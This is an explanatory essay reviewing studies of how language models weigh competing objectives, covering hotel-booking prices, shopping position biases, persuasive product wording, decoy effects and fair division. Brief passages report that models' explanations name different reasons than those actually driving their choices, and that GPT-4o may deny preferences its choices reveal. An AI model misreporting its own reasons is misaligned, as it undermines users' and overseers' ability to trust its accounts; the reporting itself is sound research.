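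The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. Equal weights predicted 69.2%, and counting which option was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. So the models traded attributes off at fairly regular but unequal rates. Dawes recommended equal weights for predicting outcomes, whereas here they are used to predict the models' choices.

To find the main attribute behind a choice, the researchers multiplied each attribute's coefficient by the difference between the options on that attribute. If efficacy has a coefficient of 1 and the chosen drug is one level better, efficacy contributes 1. If safety has a coefficient of 0.8 and the drug is two levels better, safety contributes 1.6 and is the main reason for the choice, even though its coefficient is smaller. The models named the attribute with the largest contribution 61% of the time.

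Whether 61% is good depends on how many attributes could have been the answer. When only two attributes favour the chosen option, a guess between them is right half the time. Some mismatches are harmless, because naming either of two attributes is fair when they contribute almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the inferred one 42% of the time. The rate was 11% in the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead, and those mismatches are harder to excuse.

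With more reasoning, the attribute that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen named matched the inferred one more often in all three themes. For GPT-5-nano choosing policies, the match rate rose from 55% to 75%. The match rate fell in every theme for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model. Asking models in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was produced no better match overall, at 61.3%.

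### What would a model pay for a harbour view?

When one objective is money, implied weights become prices. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a hotel room's score and every extra HK$100 takes away 0.2, the view is worth HK$300. Economists call this willingness to pay:

willingness to pay = coefficient of the feature / −(coefficient of price).

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave models 240 choices, each between two hotel rooms priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The models had to choose for a user but were given no information about that user. The last column comes from an earlier study of people, which the paper uses to give a sense of scale, not as the correct answer.

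| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

All three models' choices implied a lower price for the view than people's choices did, and a higher price for the club and free cancellation. A traveller who let Llama choose the booking, without saying that cancellation mattered, could pay up to HK$1,600 for the right to cancel.

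One possible remedy is to describe the traveller. When Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and Llama and GPT-4o chose it more than 95% of the time. When they said that a company was paying for everything and wanted the user to be as comfortable as possible, the value of club access estimated from the models' choices rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini.

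The HK$92,562 estimate should not be read literally, because prices in the experiment differed by at most HK$1,600. Any estimate above that means only that no price difference on offer could outweigh the club. The models had turned a description into something close to a strict priority. Reusens and colleagues point out that real budget travellers might still pay a little more for a flexible booking. But one set of instructions included "as budget-friendly as possible" and the other stated that someone else was paying, so ignoring comfort in the first case and price in the second is a defensible reading. The instructions are partly at fault because they don't specify how much comfort is worth in money.

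Examples of past choices were not a reliable substitute. Three examples in which the user chose the more expensive room multiplied the price of club access by 6 to 10, depending on the model. Three examples of cheap choices lowered the estimates overall, but a single clear one raised most of GPT-4o's. When the researchers combined the business traveller persona with three examples of expensive choices, Gemini appeared to prefer higher prices for their own sake, although no traveller had expressed that preference.

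### More than a description?

A fitted weight may only summarize a model's past answers. Yamin and colleagues accept that their method describes what a model does, not its internal mechanism. Fitting also produces coefficients for nearly any series of choices, much as AHP produces weights for a council whose comparisons are circular, so the weights might look plausible even if the model followed a completely different rule.

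The fitted weights are more credible if they predict results that weren't used to fit them. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute a model named in its explanation differed from the one its weights implied, and tested the effect of removing each. Deleting the implied attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the named one changed it in 36%. When they instead set both options to "medium" on the attribute, the figures were 60% and 31%. In these cases, the fitted weights predicted what would change the model's choice better than its own explanation did. The cases came from three combinations of model and theme, all with little or no reasoning.

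They also tested whether adding up the values of the attributes was the wrong model. A more flexible model, which let the value of one attribute depend on the others, predicted 80.6% of the choices, barely more than the 80.4% predicted by the plain sum. Elsewhere, the weights in a sum could not be estimated because Gemini always took the cheaper room. Price alone explained every choice, so the fit of a logit model kept improving as the price coefficient grew, without limit, and Reusens and colleagues could not report a willingness to pay. For a user, "always picks the cheaper room" is a clearer description of this behavior.

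The model's answers are also noisy. Freedman and Toni compared answers across the twelve versions and repeats of each problem, and two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. With that much variation, a rule that gives one answer per problem could match at most about 84% of the responses, even if it captured the model's priorities perfectly. The fitted weights match 80.4%, which is close to that limit, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from inconsistency rather than undiscovered priorities.

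Noise also makes single estimates unreliable. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the positions of the rooms and ran the choices again, GPT-4o's price for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365. The view's coefficient in the first run was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so much of the change may be imprecision. Noise affected the diagnosis results less. When Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted the models' probabilities by about 10% on average, the fitted cost ratios at baseline typically changed by 1% to 2.5%. Replacing each probability with the average of five answers changed the ratios by less than 2%. These changes are too small to explain the gap between the costs that models proposed and the costs they acted on.

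### Writing the objective as mathematics

If ordinary words don't specify the tradeoff, a user can put the formula in the prompt. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The user defines each objective as an uncertain quantity and states how the quantities combine. The user then instructs the model to list candidate answers, estimate each quantity for every candidate, calculate each candidate's total and return the best one. The model does all of this itself, without a program.

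Marom divides requirements into gates, which disqualify any answer that fails them, and quality contributors, which only add to the score. The utility is the product of the gates times the sum of the contributors. For the clinics, the budget is a gate, worth 1 if a plan is within budget and 0 otherwise, and the districts' benefits are contributors. Plan A has the highest utility, 1 × (9 + 2) = 11, followed by B with 10, D with 8 and C with 0.

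But the council might have said it wanted a plan that was good for North and good for South. If it considers both essential, then under Marom's guidelines it would treat each benefit as a gate and multiply them, which gives the Nash product, and B wins by 25 to 18. Writing the objective as a formula can't settle which of these the council meant, but it makes the council decide, whereas the English sentence would have left the decision to the model.

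Marom tested the method on film recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a person's ratings of 100 films and picked ten from the next 50 that the person watched, assuming the person was in the mood for romantic comedies. The test covered 20 people, with 20 attempts for each. One ordinary prompt mentioned the mood, and a stricter one told the model to suggest nothing outside romance and comedy. With all three models, the mathematical prompt consistently produced more good choices among the ten films, and placed them nearer the top of the list, than either ordinary prompt did.

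The mathematics may not account for all of the improvement. The new prompt also included instructions to generate candidates and judge each one separately on every objective, and the same steps in plain English might have helped as much. The guidelines also advise replacing vague goals with measurable events, such as an employee still being in the job after six months. This makes estimation easier, but the event may be a poor substitute for the goal, a risk that American hospitals also took when they used the cost of care as a measure of illness.

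The film test also provides little evidence about numerical weights, because it multiplied the objectives. Multiplying one objective by a weight changes every product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so such weights matter only when the objectives are added. The closest evidence on weights in sums is still the diagnosis study, in which the prompt stated the costs as exact numbers and the models only partly followed them.

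## Which irrelevant details change a model's choice?

A model could give North and South the weights the council asked for and still pick A one day and B the next because a clerk had reversed the list. Weights don't capture the effect of details like list order. Researchers have measured these effects mostly in shopping tasks, where price and quality conflict and an experimenter can rearrange the products.

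### Where an option sits on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to buy one product for a typical customer. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products on every page, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Because the products were shuffled randomly, their quality cannot explain why they sell better in some positions than in others.

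They then fitted a logit model with extra terms for the row and the column. The table shows how often each model would pick each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the fitted coefficients. A chooser who ignored position would pick each one 12.5% of the time.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
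| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row makes Claude more than five times as likely to choose it. Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini it offset a rise of about 17%.

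Favouring the top of the page could be reasonable, because real shops tend to put better matches there. But when Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, they still favoured the top. They also did so when given a plain text list with no images, so the way they read screenshots does not explain the effect. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made price count for much more, but some of the position effect remained.

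Correcting for a known bias is risky too. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A shop that had adjusted for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

### Weaker effects, and a comparison with people

Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, found much less position bias. They gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas with ten proposed answers each, and arranged the lists so that each type of answer appeared about equally often in every position. They measured position bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a complete one. It was between 0.05 and 0.09 for the ten types of answer, which they called negligible.

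That label slightly understates the effect. With ten positions, the typical deviation from an equal share is three times V, or 15% to 26% here. The least popular type of answer got 15.5% of its selections when it was listed first and 6.4% when it was listed eighth, compared with an expected 10% for each position. These figures also pool all 17 models, so opposite biases could partly cancel out. Even so, the effect is far smaller than in the mock shop, perhaps because the answers differed in substance and the models clearly preferred some of them.

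People are also sensitive to order, but only four of the 17 models tested in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) were less affected by it than people were. The study had the models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of products. Viewing a product first raised people's chance of choosing it by 4 percentage points, which could easily be noise. It raised GPT-4.1 Nano's chance by 89 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35.

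One comparison suggests that order can affect people more than models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared people in a 2006 experiment with copies of 13 models that recommended unfamiliar songs one after another. When choosers could see how many recommendations each song already had, the models' choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's did. When the list also ranked the songs by popularity, the models still moved about four times as far. Excluding one model, the models' own shift grew by about 65%, so people's must have grown nearly fourfold. But the people's layout also changed from a grid to a list when the ranking was added, and they could listen to the songs while the models only read the lyrics.

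### What a sentence can be worth

The effect of wording on a model's choice can be measured in money, just as the value of a harbour view can. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. These are the resulting price premiums for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

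| Sentence | Premium it offsets |
|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it," against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% |

Counting wins at equal prices would have hidden most of these differences. Six of the sentences won at least 95% of those comparisons, yet their premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

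Some of this influence is rational, since having 10,000 customers is a modest reason to buy a product. The last row is the clearest case of a salience effect because both sentences report the same return rate. On a $130 pair of headphones, the positive wording was worth about $29 to GPT-4o, 7.6% of the price to Claude Sonnet, and nothing to Llama 3.3 70B. The models did give little weight to some irrelevant praise. Praise from audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for praise from suitable experts.

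These premiums also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some favoured products at more than double the price, but it often ignored price differences even without a sentence to influence its choice. A large premium may therefore reflect low price sensitivity as much as the effect of the sentence.

Praise can also lead a model to break a constraint. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to read descriptions of two software tools and pick one for a task. Adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of choices by 44 points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable specification raised it by only 28 points for nano.

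In some trials the praised tool could not do the job. Neither model ever picked it when it did not cover the right region or language. But when the obstacle was a numerical limit, such as a maximum of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst with a 300 MB file, choosing a tool limited to 5 MB in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so this result is less certain than the overall effect of praise.

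### Treat or routine purchase?

A model can also respond to the story around a choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, started from an economic theory of how people do this. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is, using similar purchases from memory. The answer sets how much quality and price count in

value = *α*<sub>Q</sub> × quality − *α*<sub>P</sub> × price.

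Jam from an organic farm shop feels like a treat, so *α*<sub>Q</sub> goes up relative to *α*<sub>P</sub>, and the shopper buys the expensive jar. In a convenience store, the same jam is a staple, so the shopper buys the cheap one.

Sun and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. A sentence or two of context suggested that the purchase was either a treat or routine. Every model chose the premium version more often when the context suggested a treat, and on average they chose it more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a small reward had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest, raising premium choices by 36%.

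Most of these cues are somewhat relevant. A shopper who is "considering an upgrade" probably does want something better, and a human assistant would take that into account. The gift card is a purer test because the shopper keeps any unspent money in both versions, so 36% is a better guide than the average to how much an irrelevant detail can affect a choice.

The models' choices shifted as the theory predicts, but the weights they gave to price and quality often did not. Sun and colleagues varied price and quality separately for ten of the models. Treat cues made a model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of model-cue combinations. A user therefore can't assume that a luxurious setting simply makes a model give quality more weight.

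Earlier parts of a conversation can have the same effect. Before asking some of the smaller models about a product with no cue, the researchers showed them eight questions about other products. The models chose the premium version 74% of the time when all eight suggested treats, compared with 49% when all eight suggested routine purchases. Larger models were not reliably steadier, since the shift in Gemma 3 27B was about three times that in Gemma 3 4B. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect of cues in the four Qwen models tested, and increased it in two.

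### An option that nobody picks

Plan D should not affect the council's decision, because B beats it in both districts. But in studies of people, adding an option like D can make them more likely to choose the option that beats it. Psychologists call this the attraction or decoy effect. D makes B look good but doesn't do the same for A, because A does less for South than D does.

A chooser immune to it would keep the odds between A and B the same whatever else was on the list. The psychologist Duncan Luce formalized this by giving each option a strength *v* and setting

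*P*(A) = *v*<sub>A</sub> / (sum of the strengths of all listed options).

Adding D lowers the probabilities of choosing A and B but leaves their ratio at *v*<sub>A</sub>/*v*<sub>B</sub>. This requirement that the ratio stay constant applies to one chooser's odds, whereas Arrow's independence condition applies to a group's ranking.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether adding an irrelevant option changes the choices of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code before measuring anything, then made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev labeled customer requests and news articles by topic, choosing first between the right label and the most tempting wrong one, then again with a third label added.

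Every kind of added label changed the odds between the first two labels by more than random variation did, even an unrelated news topic to which Jev gave at most 0.1% of the probability. The typical shift in the log odds was between 0.20 and 0.52. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction. On the banking requests, an added label changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the same question. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it in 15% of cases, though in some of them Jev may have switched to the paraphrase itself.

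Suppose A and B are equally strong options and someone lists B twice under different names. Luce's formula predicts that A's chance of being chosen drops from a half to a third, which seems absurd. Tversky's elimination by aspects predicts that A keeps its half and the two versions of B share the rest. When a paraphrase of the wrong label was added, Jev's results fell between these predictions. The right label kept nearly all its probability, going from 0.656 to 0.640 where Luce's formula predicts about 0.49, but the paraphrase took only a third of the wrong label's share instead of half.

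Jev showed no decoy effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability away from the wrong answer and so helped the right one. But none of the added labels was dominated as D is, and every question had a correct answer. Rajput and colleagues leave dominated options to future work, so the council can't infer from their result whether D would help B.

### Too many options

A longer list makes it harder for a model to choose the best option. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with one right answer and increased the number of wrong ones. When choosing a hospital patient's diagnosis, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Every smaller model they tested with 640 options was right less than 10% of the time.

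Prompt length explains only part of this. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding the right passage for a question fell by 33 points as the number of options rose from 5 to 160. Adding 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text raised its accuracy on that task by 1.5 points, but lowered its accuracy on the diagnosis task by 8.5 points.

Models seem to settle on an early option and then tend not to switch to a later one. When Lin and colleagues moved the right answer further down a long list, models found it less often. With 160 diagnoses, Llama made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, which contained only about 20% of the right answers. These tasks test whether a model can recognize a correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence that list order would affect a model's choice among a council's 160 clinic plans.

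### Why close choices suffer most

Part of the reason is that the same bias changes a model's choice less often when one plan is clearly better. Suppose that listing a plan first adds 1 to the log odds that the model picks it, and listing it second subtracts 1. If two plans are equally good, the model picks the first one 73% of the time, so reversing the list changes each plan's chances by 46 percentage points. If one plan is much better, with log odds of 4 before the bias, the model picks it 99% of the time when it is first and 95% when it is second, a difference of only 4 points.

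Cherep and colleagues found that product order affected more models when the products were more alike. Order had a statistically clear effect in 4 of the 17 models for ordinary pairs, and in 13 of the 17 when both products had the same rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the second product by 2 points in ordinary pairs, by 10.5 when ratings matched and by 47 when prices matched too. GPT-5's order effect stayed within about 5 points in both matched sets, so a near tie does not always produce a strong order effect.

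Other irrelevant details also have more effect when the options are closely matched. In Wang's experiment, the first-listed tool had a 72-point advantage with nano when the two descriptions were identical, and none when only one tool covered the required region. In Rajput and colleagues' test, adding an ordinary label changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of all cases, but in 14% to 16% of cases where both original labels had a real chance of being chosen.

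Sun and colleagues measured cue effects in log odds, where a constant effect would be the same size in every choice. In seven open models, the effect was larger when the model had been undecided, so the arithmetic of probabilities may not fully explain why cues matter more in close choices. They suggest that an uncertain model relies more on the cue to infer what kind of purchase it is making.

Models can fail to choose a dominant option when its advantage is small. Allouah and colleagues showed models a set of products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that product 29% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Both did better when the ratings were further apart.

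If A and B are nearly tied under the council's weights, choosing the slightly worse one barely lowers the weighted total. Such a mistake matters little to a shopper choosing between two similar kettles, but it can matter more when the options help different people. Switching from A to B takes four points from North and gives South three, however close the totals are. Errors can also add up if they always go the same way. If a clerk lists North's preferred plan first in 20 evenly balanced decisions, a model with the bias described above will side with North in about 15 of them.

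### What the remedies cost

Asking a model twice, with the order of the options reversed, and averaging the answers prevents either option from benefiting from coming first. This doubles the computation, and it does not reveal what the model would choose without position bias. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first product in about 97% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials. Averaging over both orders would give each product a share close to 50%, which is also the result expected from a model with no preference between them.

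A milder bias distorts the average too. Suppose a model's log odds in favour of A would be 1 without any bias, giving A a 73% chance, and listing an option first adds 3 to its log odds. The model then picks A 98% of the time when A is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 55%, which makes the preference for A look much weaker than it is. The two separate answers are more useful than their average, because if they disagree, the council can see that the order decided the choice and that a person should look at it.

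Longer lists have too many possible orders to try them all. Eight products can appear in 40,320 orders, though eight of these are enough to put every product in every position once. Lin and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One shows the model the same list in several shuffled orders, then asks it to choose among the winners. The other splits the list into small groups and sends each group's winner to the next round. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the passage-finding task with 160 options.

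| Method | Accuracy | Calls to the model | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled lists | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

However, the gain from shuffling is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report an accuracy of only 54.4% for a repeat with five random seeds on what appears to be the same task, lower than with a single list. Comparing options in small groups has a different weakness, because an option that loses in an early round is eliminated. Under both methods, accuracy still fell as lists grew.

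Scoring each option in a separate question is a direct way to reduce the influence of the other options. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels hardly affected the scores. But the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev chose from a list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% for separate scoring and 85% for the list. Presenting the labels together evidently helps Jev distinguish similar ones, so scoring them separately removes a useful comparison as well as the harmful influence.

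A third approach is to have the model compare options in pairs, then rank them from the results. The usual method gives each option a strength, as in Luce's formula, and finds the strengths that best explain the results. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* options, and asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Ranking 20 plans this way takes 380 calls, and ranking 160 takes 25,440.

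The method produces a consistent ranking even if the model's answers are inconsistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to some new plan E, and E to A, the method gives all three the same strength, so they tie. The council should also check how many of the model's answers the final ranking contradicts, much as the consistency ratio does in AHP. Pairwise comparison also didn't eliminate choice overload in Lin and colleagues' tests, where accuracy still fell as the list grew.

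None of the three remedies changes how the plans are described. A plan with a glowing description keeps that description in both orders, in its own separate question and in every pair, so it may just win more consistently. Warning the model is easy but unreliable. In Wang's earlier, exploratory experiments with five models, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

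Telling a model what the user thinks of a cue can work better, but the effect can be too strong. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, their effect almost disappeared. When told that the user valued them highly, the models followed them nearly every time and mostly stopped responding to price and ratings.

Changing the descriptions had a larger effect in Wang's study. Putting each tool's limits in labelled fields and removing the praise raised nano's rate of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. About two thirds of the gain came from the fields and the rest from removing the praise. The advantage of one list position over the other also fell, from 71 points to 20. Mini benefited only from the removal of the praise. Somebody has to fill in and check the fields, and Wang did not test how well that would work.

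### What can still reach a formula

A fixed weighted sum of the planners' scores avoids most of these effects. Its totals don't depend on the order of the plans, the brochures, or earlier purchases, and it scores the 640th plan as accurately as the first. Adding an option can change the choice only if the new option wins, unless the formula sets its scales from the options listed, as TOPSIS does. The council should still decide in advance how to break ties, because otherwise the program may keep whichever tied plan came first.

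The same influences can affect a formula's result if a model supplies the numbers. A model that rates the clinic plans from their brochures may give one an 8 instead of a 6 because its brochure is better written, and the formula will use the 8. If the model rates all the plans in one prompt, their order and the neighbouring plans can affect the ratings. This is a reason to rate the plans separately, even though Rajput and colleagues found that doing so reduces accuracy. The model may also propose a higher weight for South if it has just read about a struggling hospital there.

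Brochures can sway planners too, so getting the scores from people isn't a complete defence. The safest inputs are ones that somebody can check against a record, such as the number of residents within half an hour of a clinic. If nobody can check the inputs, someone who wants a plan to win can enter exaggerated benefits without writing any flattering prose.

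## Whose interests do models favour when nobody sets the weights?

If the council sets no weights and simply asks a model to pick the fairest plan, the answer will still favour one district over the other. If the model picks A by adding the districts' weighted benefits, it gave North more than three sevenths of the weight. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) describes the general method for inferring such weights, in which an analyst starts from an allocation and finds the weights on people's gains that would make it the best one.

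If the model picks B, its rule is harder to identify, because a weighted sum that favours South, maximin and the Nash product would all select B. If C were affordable and the model still picked B, the council could rule out a weighted sum, because no weights make B the best of the three. To narrow the possibilities further, the council would need to see the model make a series of choices.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used such a series to estimate how models trade lives in one country against lives in another. The method fits a curve for each country, in which the value of saving people rises with the logarithm of their number, then finds the numbers at which two curves give equal value. If saving *n* people is worth ln *n* + 1 in one country and ln *n* in another, the model treats one life in the first as equal to about 2.7 in the second. GPT-4o's choices implied a lower value for lives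 in the United States than in China, and a lower value for lives in China than in Pakistan, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. The estimates come from hypothetical choices, so they would need testing under several wordings before anyone could treat them as the model's settled priorities.

A choice like this might come from a calculation error, a moral view that reasonable people could hold, or the wording of the question. Better calculation can fix the error but won't change the moral view.

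### Equality, envy and total benefit

"Fair" has several exact meanings. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. It is perfectly equitable if everyone places the same value on their own share. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, show the difference with an example of three goods and two people, here called Ana and Ben. Ana values a clock at 45, a ring at 20 and a painting at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

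| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana, Ben | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Ring | 45, 40 | Envy-free |
| Painting | Clock | 35, 35 | Equitable |
| Clock | Ring and painting | 45, 65 | Best for the worse-off person |
| Clock and painting | Ring | 80, 40 | Highest total |

In the equitable division, Ana would rather have Ben's clock. Checking for envy uses one person's valuations at a time, but checking for equality means comparing Ana's 35 with Ben's 35, and Arrow rejected such comparisons between people. The equitable division also gives both people less than the envy-free one does, so it is dominated unless the decision-maker wants to reduce the gap between Ana and Ben.

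Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this kind from a 2007 questionnaire study and asked four 2024 models for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. The models mostly returned Pareto-optimal divisions, even when these were very unequal, while the study's human participants more often chose equality. In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal division, 32.6% of participants proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

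In nine of the ten problems, the most equal division was not Pareto-optimal. People who chose it gave up some benefit for equality, so it is defensible for a model to choose a different division. The remaining problem is a better test because it includes 5 units of money to divide.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

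If person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and person 3 gets good 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the 5 units of money to person 2 then brings everyone to 45. This division was chosen by 55.1% of people, but it made up only 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's. Giving the money to person 3 instead would remove all envy, since person 3 values person 1's good at 50, but only 12.7% of people did that. The equal division is Pareto-optimal, so avoiding waste can't explain why the models rarely chose it. Maximizing the total could explain it, but giving person 3 both good 1 and good 3 raises the total only from 135 to 140 and leaves person 1 with at most the money.

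Hosseini and Khanna then offered the models four or five prepared divisions and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. These two models seem to recognise an equal division as fair but rarely construct one. The models' explanations suggest that this is because they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which produces large totals but seldom equality, and because they often compared values incorrectly. Gemini and Llama still chose the equal division less than 2% of the time, so their answers look more like a stable priority.

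Instructions did little to help the models construct equal divisions. When the models were told that they cared about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o succeeded about 17% of the time and the others almost never did. A program could do this easily, because there are only 4,096 ways to divide six goods among three people, even counting those that leave some goods out.

People may also ask a model whether their own share is fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models in the place of 150 people who had judged divisions of treasure among four pirates. Some shares were proportional, meaning worth at least a quarter of the treasure to their owner, and others met slightly weaker standards. When they saw only their own share, people accepted 80% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When they saw everyone's shares, the figures were 86% and 19%. The model could not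 compare shares when it saw only its own, so it must have required a larger share than people did to accept it. Seeing the other shares gave it a further reason to refuse. Han and colleagues found that the most advanced reasoning models often rejected even a proportional share once they could see one they would have preferred.

An envy-free division of indivisible things often doesn't exist. If two people want the same diamond, for example, whoever goes without it will envy the other. A model that negotiated by GPT-5.6-Terra's strict standard would turn down shares that most people would accept.

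Models accepted more than 80% of the swaps that helped both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. But people sometimes made swaps that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

Han and colleagues classified the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard the models used depended heavily on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually checked it for proportionality or envy. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they reasoned mostly about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. These are different questions, so the models were not necessarily inconsistent. But a designer who words the question also chooses the standard of fairness, perhaps without noticing.

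### Spreading work or maximizing output

A single division doesn't show whether a model would even things out over time. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of very different ability over about 100 rounds. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts. If a recipient failed a task, the allocating model could give it to another.

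Shi and colleagues treated each task as an opportunity that benefited its recipient, and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. For *n* recipients with *x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x*<sub>n</sub> tasks each,

Gini = Σ<sub>j</sub>Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>k</sub>| / (2*n*² × average number of tasks).

If one of two recipients gets 8 tasks and the other gets 2, the Gini coefficient is 12/(2 × 4 × 5) = 0.3. Fairness is 1 minus this figure, or 0.7. Efficiency is the number of successes divided by the cost of the recipients' answers, and the overall score is fairness times efficiency. The table includes simple rules that Shi and colleagues ran for comparison. The overall scores in the table are not exact products of the fairness and efficiency shown, presumably because they are averages over 63 sequences of tasks.

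| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5, high effort (last of 20 models) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Both rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. The product is itself a scalarization that the researchers chose. Someone who cared only about output would prefer the second rule by a wide margin.

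Poor calculation explains the models' results better than a moral view does. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default, since they accept severe inequality for the sake of output, but the models' low efficiency makes this doubtful. The most efficient model, Hunyuan-TurboS, reached an efficiency of 69.46, little more than half of what the output rule achieved. DeepSeek-V3 dominated GPT-5, with results that were both fairer and more efficient.

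One cause was that the models that rank highest as chatbots relied too heavily on the initial ability ratings and too little on how the recipients then performed. The models also had only the last three turns in context, which may have made it harder to track who had done what.

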